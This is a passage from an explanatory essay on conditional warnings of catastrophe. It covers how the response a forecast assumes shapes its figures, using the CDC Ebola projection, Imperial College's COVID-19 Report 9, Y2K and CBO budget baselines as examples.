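# Conditional forecasts of catastrophe: stating what response a warning assumes

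## What a conditional warning is and why the assumed response matters

A conditional warning is a warning of future harm in which the speaker states what they assume people will do, or fail to do, about the danger before the harm arrives. An example is "Without new flood defences, the town will probably be under water within fifty years." If the speaker leaves out "without new flood defences", the warning is no longer conditional, although the speaker may mean the same thing. The difference matters for epidemics, climate change, storms, computer failures and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because people can react to these dangers when they see them coming, and their reaction changes how likely the harm is. People who give such warnings often don't say how much reaction they have assumed.

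A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is. The assumed response is the preventive action, by governments, firms or individuals, that the forecaster takes as given. Let X be the catastrophe and R a particular response, which may be that nobody does anything. A conditional forecast gives the probability of X assuming R, written P(X | R) and read "the probability of X given R". An unconditional forecast, written P(X), gives the probability of X without assuming a particular response. To calculate it, a forecaster has to consider every possible response and weight the probability of X under each by how likely that response is.

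The response a forecast assumes can be a large part of what the forecaster does not know. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, the philosopher Dupuy gave a range of two to six degrees Celsius for global warming by the end of the century, and attributed half of that uncertainty to not knowing what people would do about greenhouse-gas emissions.

### Predictions and warnings

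In a short forum post, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert (2016) distinguished between predicting a disaster and warning of one. A prediction in the pure sense is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless people take appropriate action. An engineer who tells a council "that bridge is going to collapse", while fully expecting the council to close and repair it, is giving a warning and would not bet on the collapse.

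Schubert complained that speakers often mix up conditional warnings and predictions. The resulting statements look too pessimistic when read as predictions. He thought this confusion was one cause of a wider error he named sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how far people will go to avoid a bad outcome. The other cause he proposed was that extending a trend takes less mental effort than working out how people will react to it.

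Speakers may also have a motive for predicting disaster outright instead of giving a conditional warning. Audiences know that somebody will do something, so "disaster will follow if nobody acts" can leave them unmoved, while a high probability of disaster even after allowing for likely responses is alarming. Schubert suggested that this might be why people predict disasters instead of warning of them, even though such a prediction can turn out false by provoking the action that prevents the disaster. Dupuy described the same problem. People will not believe in a catastrophe until they see it as a real part of the future, but if they come to see it as fixed, they lose their reason to prevent it. He retold a parable by Günther Anders in which Noah puts on mourning for the victims of a flood that has not happened yet. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an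 ark, "so that it may become false". Dupuy argued that, on the ordinary understanding of prevention, such an announcement is not strictly a prediction, because the speaker claims only to know what the future would have been without preventive measures.

Audiences can also mistake a conditional warning for an unconditional prediction. In the discussion below Schubert's post, one participant quoted a list of failed prophecies that began with Thomas Malthus, who supposedly predicted that the world would run out of food. Another replied that Malthus had said this would happen if population grew without limit, which he did not think was inevitable. More than two centuries after Malthus wrote, readers still disagree over whether he made a prediction that failed or a conditional statement that nobody has tested.

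Schubert's definition of a warning includes the phrase "unless appropriate action is taken", but does not specify how much action is appropriate. A publicity campaign, a national law and an international treaty all count as action, so a speaker who says "unless we act" describes little beyond the world in which nobody does anything. A useful conditional warning needs to describe the response R specifically enough for other people to check later whether it happened.

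### Conditional prediction in Popper

More than fifty years before Schubert's post, the philosopher of science Karl Popper drew a related distinction. In an essay on prediction and prophecy in the social sciences in *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) argued that ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. A physicist can say under which conditions a boiler will explode, and an economist can say that a black market will develop if goods are short, prices are controlled and there is no effective system of punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the general form as "if X takes place, then Y will take place", in contrast to the unconditional prophecy "Y will take place".

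Science also yields unconditional predictions, but only by combining a conditional prediction with the premise that its condition holds. Popper's example was a physician whose patient has scarlet fever. Medical knowledge supplies the conditional prediction that people with scarlet fever develop a certain rash, and the diagnosis establishes that this patient has scarlet fever. Together they entail that the patient will develop the rash. Popper held that such reasoning can produce long-term prophecies only for systems that are "well-isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system comes close enough for astronomers to predict eclipses far ahead, but he thought modern society was very different.

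Popper was criticising Marxism and other philosophies that claim to have discovered the course of history, not estimates of risk, but his analysis also identifies a weakness in many warnings of catastrophe. The claim that a disease will infect millions if nobody changes their behaviour may rest on measured rates of transmission, but the claim that nobody will change rests on a judgement about politics and human nature, which no comparable science supports. A forecaster can avoid committing to a single response by giving each possible response a probability. Popper's argument does not rule this out, since it concerns what one can derive from scientific laws, not what one may reasonably bet on. But the probabilities of the responses will usually be less well supported than the rest of the calculation.

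### One set of beliefs, three headlines

Suppose a forecaster considers three possible responses to some danger and holds the beliefs in this table.

| Response | Probability of the response | Probability of catastrophe given the response | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Partial | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Strong | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |

The unconditional forecast is the sum of the products:

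P(X) = (0.10 × 0.60) + (0.60 × 0.20) + (0.30 × 0.05) = 0.195, or 19.5%.

A newspaper could report the risk of catastrophe as 60%, 20% or 19.5% without misreporting what the forecaster believes. The risk is 60% if nobody acts, 20% given the most likely response, and 19.5% averaged over all the responses. A government that wanted to reassure the public about its own ambitious plan could also honestly cite 5%, a twelfth of the highest figure.

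The 20% and 19.5% forecasts are close only by coincidence. If the forecaster became more pessimistic about governments, and now gave no response a probability of 30% and a strong response only 10%, the unconditional forecast would rise to 30.5%, while the forecast given a partial response would stay at 20%. Anyone who follows only the unconditional forecast would see it jump eleven points and could easily take this for bad news about the hazard, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the hazard itself.

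A single figure can also hide a disagreement. Suppose one forecaster thinks a strong response would cut the probability of catastrophe from 60% to 5%, and puts the overall probability at 19.5% after weighing how likely each response is. A second forecaster thinks the probability is 20% whatever anyone does. Their overall figures are almost the same, but they disagree about whether the response would work, which is what an official deciding whether to pay for it most needs to know. Two people with identical beliefs can also appear to disagree if one publishes the 60% figure, which assumes no response, and the other publishes the overall figure of 19.5%.

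The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* conjectures, without giving data, that estimates of the risk from AI vary so widely partly because forecasters assume different responses without saying so. Some assume that companies will invest heavily in safety or that governments will regulate strictly, and others assume neither. One reader commented that many apparently unconditional predictions are better understood as predictions about a "default trajectory". That is plausible, but it leaves open what each forecaster regards as the default.

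### The preparedness paradox

The assumed response also matters after the danger has passed. If people prevent a disaster, no disaster occurs to justify the cost of prevention, and the danger can look as if it had never been serious. This is called the preparedness paradox. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Dupuy quotes, said of alarmists that "to have been wrong may have been their merit," and thought it the height of injustice to mock them when the disaster had been prevented.

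Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Pandemics*, explain how the paradox arises in an epidemic. If a disease puts many of its victims in intensive care, even a modest number of infections will overwhelm hospitals, so successful control means keeping infections very low. Most people then know nobody who is ill, and they can mistake the absence of illness among their friends for proof of an overreaction. Contreras and colleagues present this as a conceptual principle and do not measure how many people reason that way. They call this effect the "prevention paradox", a name also used for an older, different idea. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* attributes the older idea to Geoffrey Rose, who observed that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part.

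The best-known example outside medicine is the Y2K bug. For decades programmers had stored years as two digits, and many people feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read the year as 1900 and fail. Scientific American put the cost of the preparations at more than $100 billion in the United States and more than $250 billion worldwide. The date passed quietly. Thomas (2017), who had led Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K services, described a growing feeling afterwards that the problem had been a myth or a scam. The former American official Clarke says in *Y2K's 25th Anniversary* that those in charge knew critics would accuse them of having "cried wolf" if they did very well.

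Storms produce a milder version every year. After Cyclone Vaianu reached New Zealand in April 2026 and spared many places the worst, people asked whether the warnings had been an overreaction. The Spinoff's opinion piece *Severe weather warnings aren’t predictions* (2026) points out that everyone notices cancelled plans and empty supermarket shelves, but nobody can see the losses that did not happen. *The Preparedness Paradox* (Pande, 2026) reports that Portugal's opposition made a similar charge against its government after Storm Charles in November 2026. Storms also differ from Y2K because preparation cannot weaken a cyclone, so winds that turn out lighter than feared may simply be luck.

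### Why an unstated response protects a warning

When a predicted disaster does not happen, there are therefore at least three possible explanations: prevention worked, people were lucky, or the warning was exaggerated. The preparedness paradox is the mistake of assuming that the warning was exaggerated. The person who gave the warning can make the opposite mistake and assume that prevention worked. Since somebody has nearly always done something to prevent the disaster, that person can nearly always claim that the warning was right, whether or not the disaster happens.

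In *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from pseudo-science, Popper (1957) treated this kind of safety as a defect. He argued that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and that a theory no conceivable event could refute is not scientific. He accused astrologers of a "soothsayer's trick", predicting so vaguely that the prediction can hardly fail, and Marx's followers of reinterpreting their theory after its predictions had failed. A warning with no stated response allows both, because its condition is vague at the start and the speaker can fill it in once the outcome is known.

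Stating the response removes much of this protection, but not all of it. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% whatever people do. If nobody acts and no catastrophe follows, the forecaster in the table gave that outcome a probability of 40% and the sceptic gave it 98%. The outcome was about two and a half times as likely on the sceptic's view, which is evidence against the forecaster's view but doesn't refute it. If people respond strongly and no catastrophe follows, the two probabilities are 95% and 98%, so the outcome barely distinguishes the two views. A warning that leads to a strong response is therefore hard to test even when its author clearly states the response it assumes.

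Y2K shows both why a forecast should state its condition and how people avoid being held to it. In *Y2K*, the economist Quiggin writes that he was one of a small group of sceptics who predicted that little would go wrong, even for the schools, businesses and entire countries that had done little or nothing to prepare. The dominant view was that large organisations in the English-speaking world had mostly fixed the problem and that results elsewhere would be dire. Governments advised travellers to avoid Italy and Russia. Both forecasts covered places that had prepared little, and the sceptics' forecast did better, but Quiggin recalls that "everyone claimed victory". Defenders of the effort have since argued, as in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, that software companies sent out patches worldwide, so the work of others protected countries that did little for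 themselves.

That answer may be correct, but it changes the condition after the result is in. A revised condition should be judged by evidence that does not depend on the quiet outcome. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, two astronomers saved Newton's theory by supposing that an unseen planet existed and calculating its position. An observer then found Neptune close to that position. Defenders of the Y2K effort have some independent evidence, because code reviews and rehearsals found faults before the date. It supports the claim that particular systems would have failed, and Quiggin himself agrees that it was important to fix systems such as GPS. It does much less to show that Russia or Italy would have suffered the disruption forecast for them, and Quiggin notes that almost nobody seriously researched the size of the problem.

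Several questions remain. What can we learn from projections that assume nobody reacts, such as those for Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020, and what changes if the forecaster assumes that current policy continues instead? Can a forecaster include the likely response when the forecast itself may change that response? Does "if nobody acts" mean that we learn nobody acted, or that something prevented people from acting, and is the probability the same in both cases? How do forecasting platforms, the websites that collect and score people's predictions, handle conditional questions, and how can anyone grade a forecast whose condition never came true? Should people who issue warnings have to state the response they assume? And when researchers publish a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, what response do they assume from everyone else?

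## Projections that assume nobody acts

The simplest assumption a forecaster can make about the response to a danger is that there will be none. A projection of the harm that would occur if nobody took preventive measures is called a no-action baseline. Two well-known examples are the projection of Ebola cases that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published in September 2014 and the projection of COVID-19 deaths that a team at Imperial College London published in March 2020. Both groups stated what response they assumed and did not expect the assumption to hold, but many people who repeated the figures left this out.

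### The CDC's Ebola projection

By the end of August 2014, West African countries had reported 3,685 cases of Ebola, and the total in Liberia and Sierra Leone was doubling about every 20 days. According to the AP article *CDC's top modeler makes estimates and courts controversy*, CDC officials asked the agency's disease modeller, Martin Meltzer, how bad the epidemic could get if nobody did anything and how far extra aid could slow it. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) answered both questions with a spreadsheet model in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*.

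The model follows people day by day as they catch the virus, incubate it, become infectious, and recover or die. It divides patients into three groups: those in hospitals or specialised treatment units, those at home or in a community setting with precautions against transmission, and those at home with no effective isolation. The researchers adjusted each group's transmission risk and share of patients, along with the number of imported cases, until the model's totals matched the reported ones. In the fitted model, a patient without effective isolation infects 1.8 other people on average, compared with 0.12 for a patient in hospital and 0.18 for one at home or in a community setting with precautions.

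In late August about 10% of Liberia's patients were in treatment units and 8% in safer settings outside them. The average patient therefore infected about one and a half others, and the epidemic grew:

(0.10 × 0.12) + (0.08 × 0.18) + (0.82 × 1.8) ≈ 1.5

If 25% of patients were in treatment units and 45% in safer settings, the average would fall below one and the epidemic would shrink:

(0.25 × 0.12) + (0.45 × 0.18) + (0.30 × 1.8) ≈ 0.65

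For the first scenario, Meltzer and colleagues extended the existing trend to 20 January 2015 "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior" and projected 550,000 cases in the two countries. Most of that total comes from compounding. The model gave 8,000 cases by the end of September. Liberia's cases were doubling in less than 20 days, and even doubling every 20 days would turn 8,000 cases into nearly 390,000 by 20 January.

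The projection assumed that health workers would continue the isolation they were already providing, but that no further action would be taken. Existing measures were so limited that this differed little from a strict no-action baseline. The projection also assumed that ordinary people would not change their behavior.

The better-known figure of 1.4 million is for the same scenario, adjusted for unreported cases. The researchers used the model to calculate that Liberia's reported cases should have filled 143 hospital beds on 28 August, while experts estimated that about 320 were in use. From this gap the researchers derived a correction factor of 2.5, meaning three unreported cases for every two reported ones. They acknowledged that one factor might not suit a whole country and that it could change over time, but they applied this factor, calculated from one day's beds in Liberia, to both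 countries for the following five months.

For the second future, they raised the share of patients in treatment units or safer settings in steps to about 70% by late December. The epidemic would then almost be over by 20 January. They also calculated the effect of delay, using a scenario in which the increase came entirely from treatment units. Starting the increase a month later than 23 September would roughly triple the epidemic's peak, from 1,335 to 4,178 new cases a day before correction for underreporting.

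Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as governments carried out the measures they had just announced. Their own projection ran almost five months past the last data, but they suggested that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, because people could spontaneously change their contacts or burial practices.

### Comparing both futures with the reported cases

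AP reported that the projection was 65 times too high, roughly the ratio of 1.4 million to 21,000. But the 1.4 million includes unreported cases and the 21,000 does not. The 21,000 also includes Guinea, which the CDC had left out of the projection. A fact sheet from USAID (2015), the American aid agency, gives 8,478 reported cases in Liberia and 10,340 in Sierra Leone as of 21 January 2015, a total of 18,818. The projection for reported cases in those two countries was 550,000, about 29 times as many.

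The other scenario is harder to compare because Meltzer and colleagues showed its total only in a chart. In *Ebola Outbreak Finally Receding in Sierra Leone; CDC Modeling Was Incredibly Accurate*, a blogger at emptywheel read the chart as showing nearly 10,000 reported cases, and 25,000 to 30,000 after correction.

| | Reported cases | Corrected for underreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Projection with no further action | 550,000 | 1.4 million |
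| Projection with about 70% of patients isolated (possibly Liberia only) | nearly 10,000 | 25,000–30,000 |
| Actual count, Liberia | 8,478 | about 21,000 if the factor of 2.5 held |
| Actual count, Liberia and Sierra Leone | 18,818 | about 47,000 if the factor of 2.5 held |

The blogger called the model "incredibly accurate" because about 21,000 reported cases fell between the chart's two figures, but this again compares reported cases with corrected ones. It is also unclear which countries the chart covers, because its caption mentions only Liberia while the description beside it mentions both countries. The projection of nearly 10,000 was close to the 8,478 cases reported if the chart covers Liberia alone, but the reported count was almost double the projection if it covers both countries.

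Some evidence suggests that Liberia's actual response resembled the one in the scenario. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, a later review by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues of their own work, cites an analysis estimating that, from 23 September to 31 October 2014, about 20% of patients were in treatment units and 35% were in community settings that limited transmission. The scenario had assumed 25% and 30% for most of that period. So the model may have done well for Liberia under the response that occurred. This result gives some support to the model's account of isolation but does not confirm that there would have been 550,000 cases without more isolation.

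### How people reported and defended the figure

Some headlines kept the condition. NBC's mentioned a huge spike "without action", and National Geographic gave Weintraub (2014) the headline *Ebola Epidemic Could Top a Million Victims If Not Contained, CDC Warns*. Two headlines in KFF's *Media Sources Continue To Report On CDC, WHO Estimates Of Ebola’s Spread*, a list of coverage from 23 September, left the condition out. The Hill's was that cases "could hit 1.4M by January", and Reuters had "U.S. forecasts more than 500,000 Ebola cases in West Africa". Someone who saw only the Reuters headline would reasonably have thought that the American government expected that many cases.

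The New York Times left the condition out of its headline but described the scenarios as hypothetical in its second paragraph. It also quoted the "gut feeling" of the CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, that the action under way would prevent the worst case. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Don't treat worst-case scenarios as facts* (2014) criticised the press for covering an unlikely outcome as though it were probable, but the article wrongly called 8,000 cases by the end of September the best case and 21,000 the worst. Both figures assumed the same response and differed only in the correction for underreporting.

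The phrase "worst case", which CDC staff also used, added to the confusion because it suggests the unlucky end of a range of possible outcomes. The 550,000 figure was the model's central result under one assumption about the response, and the researchers gave no error range for it. In a true worst case, existing treatment units might have closed as their staff fell ill.

In November, Frieden told a Senate hearing that the CDC no longer thought the projections would "come to pass" (Medical Xpress, 2014). Meltzer defended them as warnings, and AP quoted him as saying "I am not sorry". In Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models*, he described the message to policymakers as "if we don't do something, this is what will happen". He had left new treatment units out of the forecast, he explained, because adding a hundred to the model took two lines of code,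 while building them and seeing that they worked was much harder. In Popular Science's *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted*, he said his team knew, or "very much hoped", that they would be wrong.

Some later accounts omitted the condition. KAZU (2015), a public radio station, called the 1.4 million "wildly inflated" and listed it among forecasts that had missed. Slate (2015) instead concluded that "the authors were right." It noted that the CDC had estimated what would happen if things stayed the same, that things had changed, and that the researchers had said the high figures would then become very unlikely.

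### The critics' case

Slate's verdict is right about the condition, but it does not settle whether the model was good. If the condition fails, the low case count can neither refute nor support the projection, though critics had other evidence.

King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, tested a common way of fitting epidemic models. They simulated outbreaks with a known rate of spread, then fitted simple models without random variation to the running total of cases. Each total includes all the earlier ones, so errors carry forward and the data look smoother than they are. Ranges that should have contained the true rate 99% of the time contained it only about 25% of the time. The CDC also fitted its model to running totals, checking the match by eye. But King and colleagues found little bias in the average estimate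 of the rate of spread, so their result is a good reason to distrust the projection's apparent precision but doesn't explain why the figure was so high.

Gerardo Chowell, an epidemiologist at Georgia State University, had a better explanation. He told International Business Times that the CDC had given "no consideration" to the fact that people would change their behaviour. This is unfair to the CDC's paper, which mentioned behaviour change in the condition attached to its projection and again among its limitations, but Chowell was right that the calculation left it out. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, by Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, examined case counts for individual districts, which became public only in November 2014. National totals had appeared to grow exponentially, but local outbreaks generally slowed after a few rounds of transmission.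 In Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth had fallen below exponential by April 2014, before any large outside intervention.

Chowell and colleagues attributed this slowing to two causes whose relative importance is hard to measure. People became more careful, and the virus spread mainly within families and other small groups, where it soon ran out of new people to infect. The CDC's projection assumed that people would not become more careful, so the effect of their care does not count against the model. Clustering would have slowed the epidemic even if nobody had changed anything, so leaving it out was an error. The CDC may also have overcorrected for underreporting. The Economist's *Predictions with a purpose* cites work at Yale University suggesting that clustering made cases easier to find, and that fewer had gone unnoticed than the CDC supposed.

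Other projections of this kind, besides the CDC's, also came out too high. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 studies and found 22 models that forecast case totals assuming no additional interventions or changes in behaviour. Eighteen of them overestimated the number of cases. The average percentage error rose by 29% with each additional week of lead time. It was 90% lower in models with a feature that limited growth, such as a term that gradually reduced transmission or a more realistic pattern of contacts.

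This is strong evidence that such projections made poor predictions of the West African epidemic. It is weaker evidence that they were wrong on their own terms, because Chretien and colleagues compared them with what happened after aid had arrived and people had changed their behaviour. A term that reduces transmission can improve a forecast without showing why transmission fell. (Researchers have ways of separating a model's own error from the effect of changed conditions, which a later section covers.)

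### Imperial College's Report 9

The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who had served on the World Health Organization's Ebola response team, told The Economist that one purpose of the Ebola projections was "to wake up the world". Five years later Ferguson led the team that produced the best-known projection of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 16 March 2020, *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) estimated that an unmitigated epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

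Their simulation modelled infection passing between individuals in households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. The main run used a basic reproduction number, R0, of 2.4, meaning that each infected person infects an average of 2.4 others when nobody is yet immune. If nothing slowed the virus, 81% of the population would catch it. The researchers estimated that 0.9% of infected people in Great Britain would die. In a population of about 65 million, these rates give roughly 470,000 deaths, close to the simulation's total.

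Ferguson and colleagues introduced this scenario as what would happen "In the (unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". Earlier in the report, they wrote that people were "highly likely" to change their behaviour significantly even without government orders. They therefore effectively said that the assumption behind their most famous figure would probably not hold.

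The paper then compared this scenario with two strategies, mitigation and suppression. Mitigation would slow the epidemic without stopping it. Its most effective version combined isolation of people with symptoms, quarantine of their households and social distancing by people over 70. This would roughly halve deaths, to about 250,000 in Great Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States, but demand for intensive care would still reach at least eight times the available capacity. Suppression would push the reproduction number below one through stricter measures, including social distancing by everyone, which governments would switch on and off until a vaccine arrived. With R0 at 2.4, projected deaths in Great Britain under suppression ranged from 8,700 to 98,000 over two years, depending on the measures and how early each round began.

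The assumed response had a much larger effect on these totals than R0 did. Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increased the no-action total by about a third, from 410,000 to 550,000. The fatality rate mattered more than R0, since its plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4% could change the total by a factor of three and a half. But at the same R0 and fatality rate, the no-action total was between five and nearly sixty times the totals under suppression.

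Later accounts kept different parts of the condition. *UK assessments*, from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, gave the figures "in the absence of control measures" but omitted both spontaneous changes in behaviour and the word "unlikely". *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities* kept the word "unmitigated" and gave the full range of 410,000 to 550,000 beside the much lower range under suppression. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, a critique of lockdowns, was less accurate. It gave 510,000 British deaths by mid-April as the result of not keeping suppression in force, but in Report 9 mid-April was roughly when intensive care would first run out of beds, and daily deaths would peak about three months into the epidemic. A country that rejected suppression could also still choose mitigation, for which the British figure was 250,000.

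### Official measures and private caution

"If nobody acts" can mean that governments do nothing, or that private individuals do nothing either. The CDC and Imperial teams both excluded official measures and private caution, and both said so. But people remember the shorter labels. Report 9's charts label the scenario "Do nothing", which a reader would naturally take to refer only to the government.

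A draft paper by Riley (2020) shows how much private caution could reduce projected deaths. Riley, an epidemiologist at Imperial and a member of the Report 9 team, wrote it a week before Report 9 for a group of modellers advising the British government. In a simple model of the United Kingdom, an unmitigated epidemic killed 2.65 million people in 18 months, and mitigation that went to plan reduced this to 1.74 million. Riley thought that mitigation was unlikely to go to plan and that, once intensive care was full, frightened people would see less of each other whatever the policy was. When he added this reaction to the model, deaths fell to 446,000. In two other versions, where people reacted later or less strongly, deaths were just over 800,000.

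These results come from a deliberately simple model, not from measurements of how people behave. Riley expected people to change their own behaviour, but he also expected the authorities to stop people from leaving the worst-hit areas. In support of the first expectation, he wrote that during outbreaks of SARS, MERS and Ebola, people who knew about the danger had greatly reduced their contacts and risky behaviour regardless of official policy.

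The Ebola epidemic also shows how hard it can be to separate the two kinds of response. Popular Science described how Doctors Without Borders worked with community leaders in Liberia's Lofa county to teach people how the virus spread, and people changed their habits. In Sierra Leone, people stopped shaking hands and gradually accepted safer burials. A family that gives up washing a relative's body has made a private decision, but an official campaign may have prompted it. A forecaster who says "no government action" has to decide whether that rules out public information, since without it many people would not know what to be careful about.

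The choice of baseline matters most when someone estimates how many lives a policy saved. Suppose 510,000 people would die if neither the government nor anyone else reacted, 300,000 would die if people were careful but the government did nothing, and 100,000 die under a lockdown. The lockdown saved 410,000 lives compared with the first scenario, but 200,000 compared with the second. The second figure is the right measure of what the government's decision achieved, because people would have been careful anyway. *Potential impact of intervention strategies on COVID-19 transmission in Malawi* estimated that existing measures could avert 54,400 of the 134,300 deaths projected in an unmitigated epidemic. How much of that benefit to credit to the measures likewise depends on what Malawians would have done without them.

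### What a no-action baseline can and cannot tell us

A no-action baseline is useful for showing how much is at stake. Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020), who modelled the British epidemic in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand*, described projecting its unmitigated size as crucial to early policy. A government considering school closures needs to know whether doing nothing would mean a bad winter or overwhelmed hospitals. In Report 9's no-action scenario, there were thirty times more critically ill patients than beds at the peak.

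A no-action projection can also help show how much a response would achieve, even if its totals are wrong. If the true fatality rate were half of what Ferguson and colleagues assumed, projected British deaths would fall from 510,000 to 255,000 without action and from 250,000 to 125,000 with mitigation. Mitigation would still prevent about half of the deaths. The researchers reported that varying R0 and the fatality rate made little difference to the relative effectiveness of different policies. Leaving out private caution distorts this comparison more, because people are likely to be most careful when the epidemic is worst. The omission therefore inflates the no-action total more than the others and makes official action look more effective than it is.

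The CDC called its Ebola estimates "a warning and a call to action" in its *Questions and Answers* (2014), and Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues credit them with contributing to the rapid increase in aid that followed. By March 2015 ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion. Other factors also prompted that aid, including a United Nations assessment of what the response required, so nobody can say how much of it resulted from the projection of 1.4 million cases. David Ozonoff, an environmental health professor at Boston University, told AP that calling an estimate's purpose motivational was another way of saying it was not scientific. A sound conditional estimate can also motivate people, so his criticism goes too far, but it is fair when the more frightening projection is publicised without its condition or the projection published with it.

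A no-action baseline is a best guess only if the forecaster expects nobody to react. In the terms of the previous section, it gives P(X | R) for one response R, which may be very unlikely. Chowell and colleagues recommend treating any early epidemic forecast that extends more than a few weeks ahead as a scenario evaluation, because nobody can fully predict how governments and the public will react.

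A projection that assumes nobody acts is not necessarily an upper limit. Report 9's total of 510,000 deaths left out the extra deaths that would follow if hospitals could not treat everyone. Riley included them by assuming that the share of infected people who die would rise from 1% to 5% once intensive care was full. This is the main reason his unmitigated total was about five times as high, even though he assumed a lower R0. Two researchers who assume nobody acts can therefore publish very different figures, depending on what else they assume will go wrong.

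## Projections that assume current policy stays in place

Forecasters of the national debt or the climate usually start from a current-policy baseline, a projection that assumes existing laws and measures continue and no new ones are added. Governments have been taxing, spending and regulating in these areas for decades, so assuming that nobody acts makes less sense than it does at the start of a new epidemic, when such a world is at least easy to imagine.

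People use "current policy" in at least four ways. Suppose a government pays towns a grant for flood defences. The grant expires in two years, but parliament has always renewed it before. The minister has promised to double it, and spending on it has grown by 3% a year for a decade. A forecaster who follows the law as written assumes that the grant ends in two years. One who follows policy as practised assumes that parliament renews it at today's level. A third might count the minister's promise and assume the grant doubles, and a fourth might assume that spending keeps growing by 3% a year. Each would project a different number of flooded towns in 2050, and each could say that the projection assumed current policy.

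Projections that include pledges or future tightening of policy assume measures that nobody has enacted, so they are not strictly current-policy baselines. But agencies often publish the two kinds side by side, and headline writers mix them up.

### Budgets under the law as written

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives the US Congress non-partisan budget estimates, publishes the best-known baseline projection based on current law. CBO says it shows what the budget and the economy would look like if tax and spending laws "generally remained unchanged". The February 2026 edition projects a deficit of $1.9 trillion for 2026 and federal debt of 120% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2036.

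CBO explained in a 2025 letter to Senator Jeff Merkley that rules in a 1985 budget law require it to make this assumption. The rules spare a non-partisan agency from guessing which laws Congress will pass, and they give every bill a common starting point.

They also make the baseline a poor guide to what will happen, because Congress often gives a tax break an expiry date and later extends it. Under current law, CBO projects that debt will rise from 99% of GDP to 175% in 2056. In *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, the economists Auerbach and Gale (2026) assumed instead that Congress would extend the temporary parts of the 2025 tax law and maintain government services, and they projected debt of 211% of GDP in 2056. The difference of 36 percentage points comes entirely from how each projection defines "no change".

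### One tax bill, two totals

In 2025 this choice became a political fight. Many of the tax cuts Congress had passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of the year, and Republicans wanted to make them permanent in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. This would cost trillions of dollars compared with existing law, under which taxes would rise, but nothing compared with existing policy, because people were already paying the lower rates.

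CBO scored the bill both ways. For the second score, it used a baseline that the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee had adjusted to assume the tax cuts would continue. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) gives both totals for the Senate's version, and the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* gives both for CBO's final estimate.

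| Effect on deficits over ten years | Against the law as written | Against policy as practised |
|---|---|---|
| Senate version, June 2025 | adds nearly $3.3 trillion | saves $507.6 billion |
| Final estimate | adds $3.4 trillion | saves $366 billion |

The choice of baseline therefore changed the sign of the estimate as well as its size. In each row the totals differ by about $3.8 trillion, roughly the cost of continuing the 2017 tax cuts. CBO assumed the same tax rates and revenue in both scores. The only difference was whether it counted the extension as an effect of the bill or as part of the baseline. White House officials separately argued, the Washington Examiner reported, that economic growth from the bill would offset the increase in the deficit.

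Supporters of the practised-policy baseline had a reasonable point, since a family whose tax rate stays the same does not feel it has received a tax cut. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the White House budget director, Russ Vought, accused "so-called fiscal watchdogs" of misleading the public by not assuming that current tax law would continue. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* called current law the more appropriate baseline. Its figure for the Senate's version was higher than CBO's because it added nearly $700 billion of interest.

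The critics' case is stronger when the 2017 and 2025 laws are considered together. In 2017 Congress kept down the official cost of the tax cuts by scheduling many of them to expire, and CBO counted no cost for those cuts after that. If Congress then extends them and measures the extension against a baseline that already includes them, the cost of the later years never appears in any bill's total. Congress could pass any permanent tax cut this way, by enacting it for a short time and then renewing it at no official cost.

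The White House also did not apply the assumption consistently. It assumed that old temporary tax breaks would continue, but the Daily Caller News Foundation noted that estimates by the Council of Economic Advisers assumed some of the bill's new ones, such as those for tips and overtime pay, would expire in 2028. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated that making the new ones permanent would cost $1.5 trillion. CBO later made a smaller estimate for ten of the law's temporary provisions. American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill* reports that keeping them would add $858 billion and bring the law's total cost, with interest, from $4.1 trillion to about $5 trillion.

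Much of the quarrel came from using one number both to predict the debt and to measure what a bill costs. A debt forecast should probably assume that Congress will extend popular tax cuts, as Auerbach and Gale's did, but an estimate of a bill's cost needs a baseline that does not already contain the bill's main provision.

### Social Security and the cuts that the law requires

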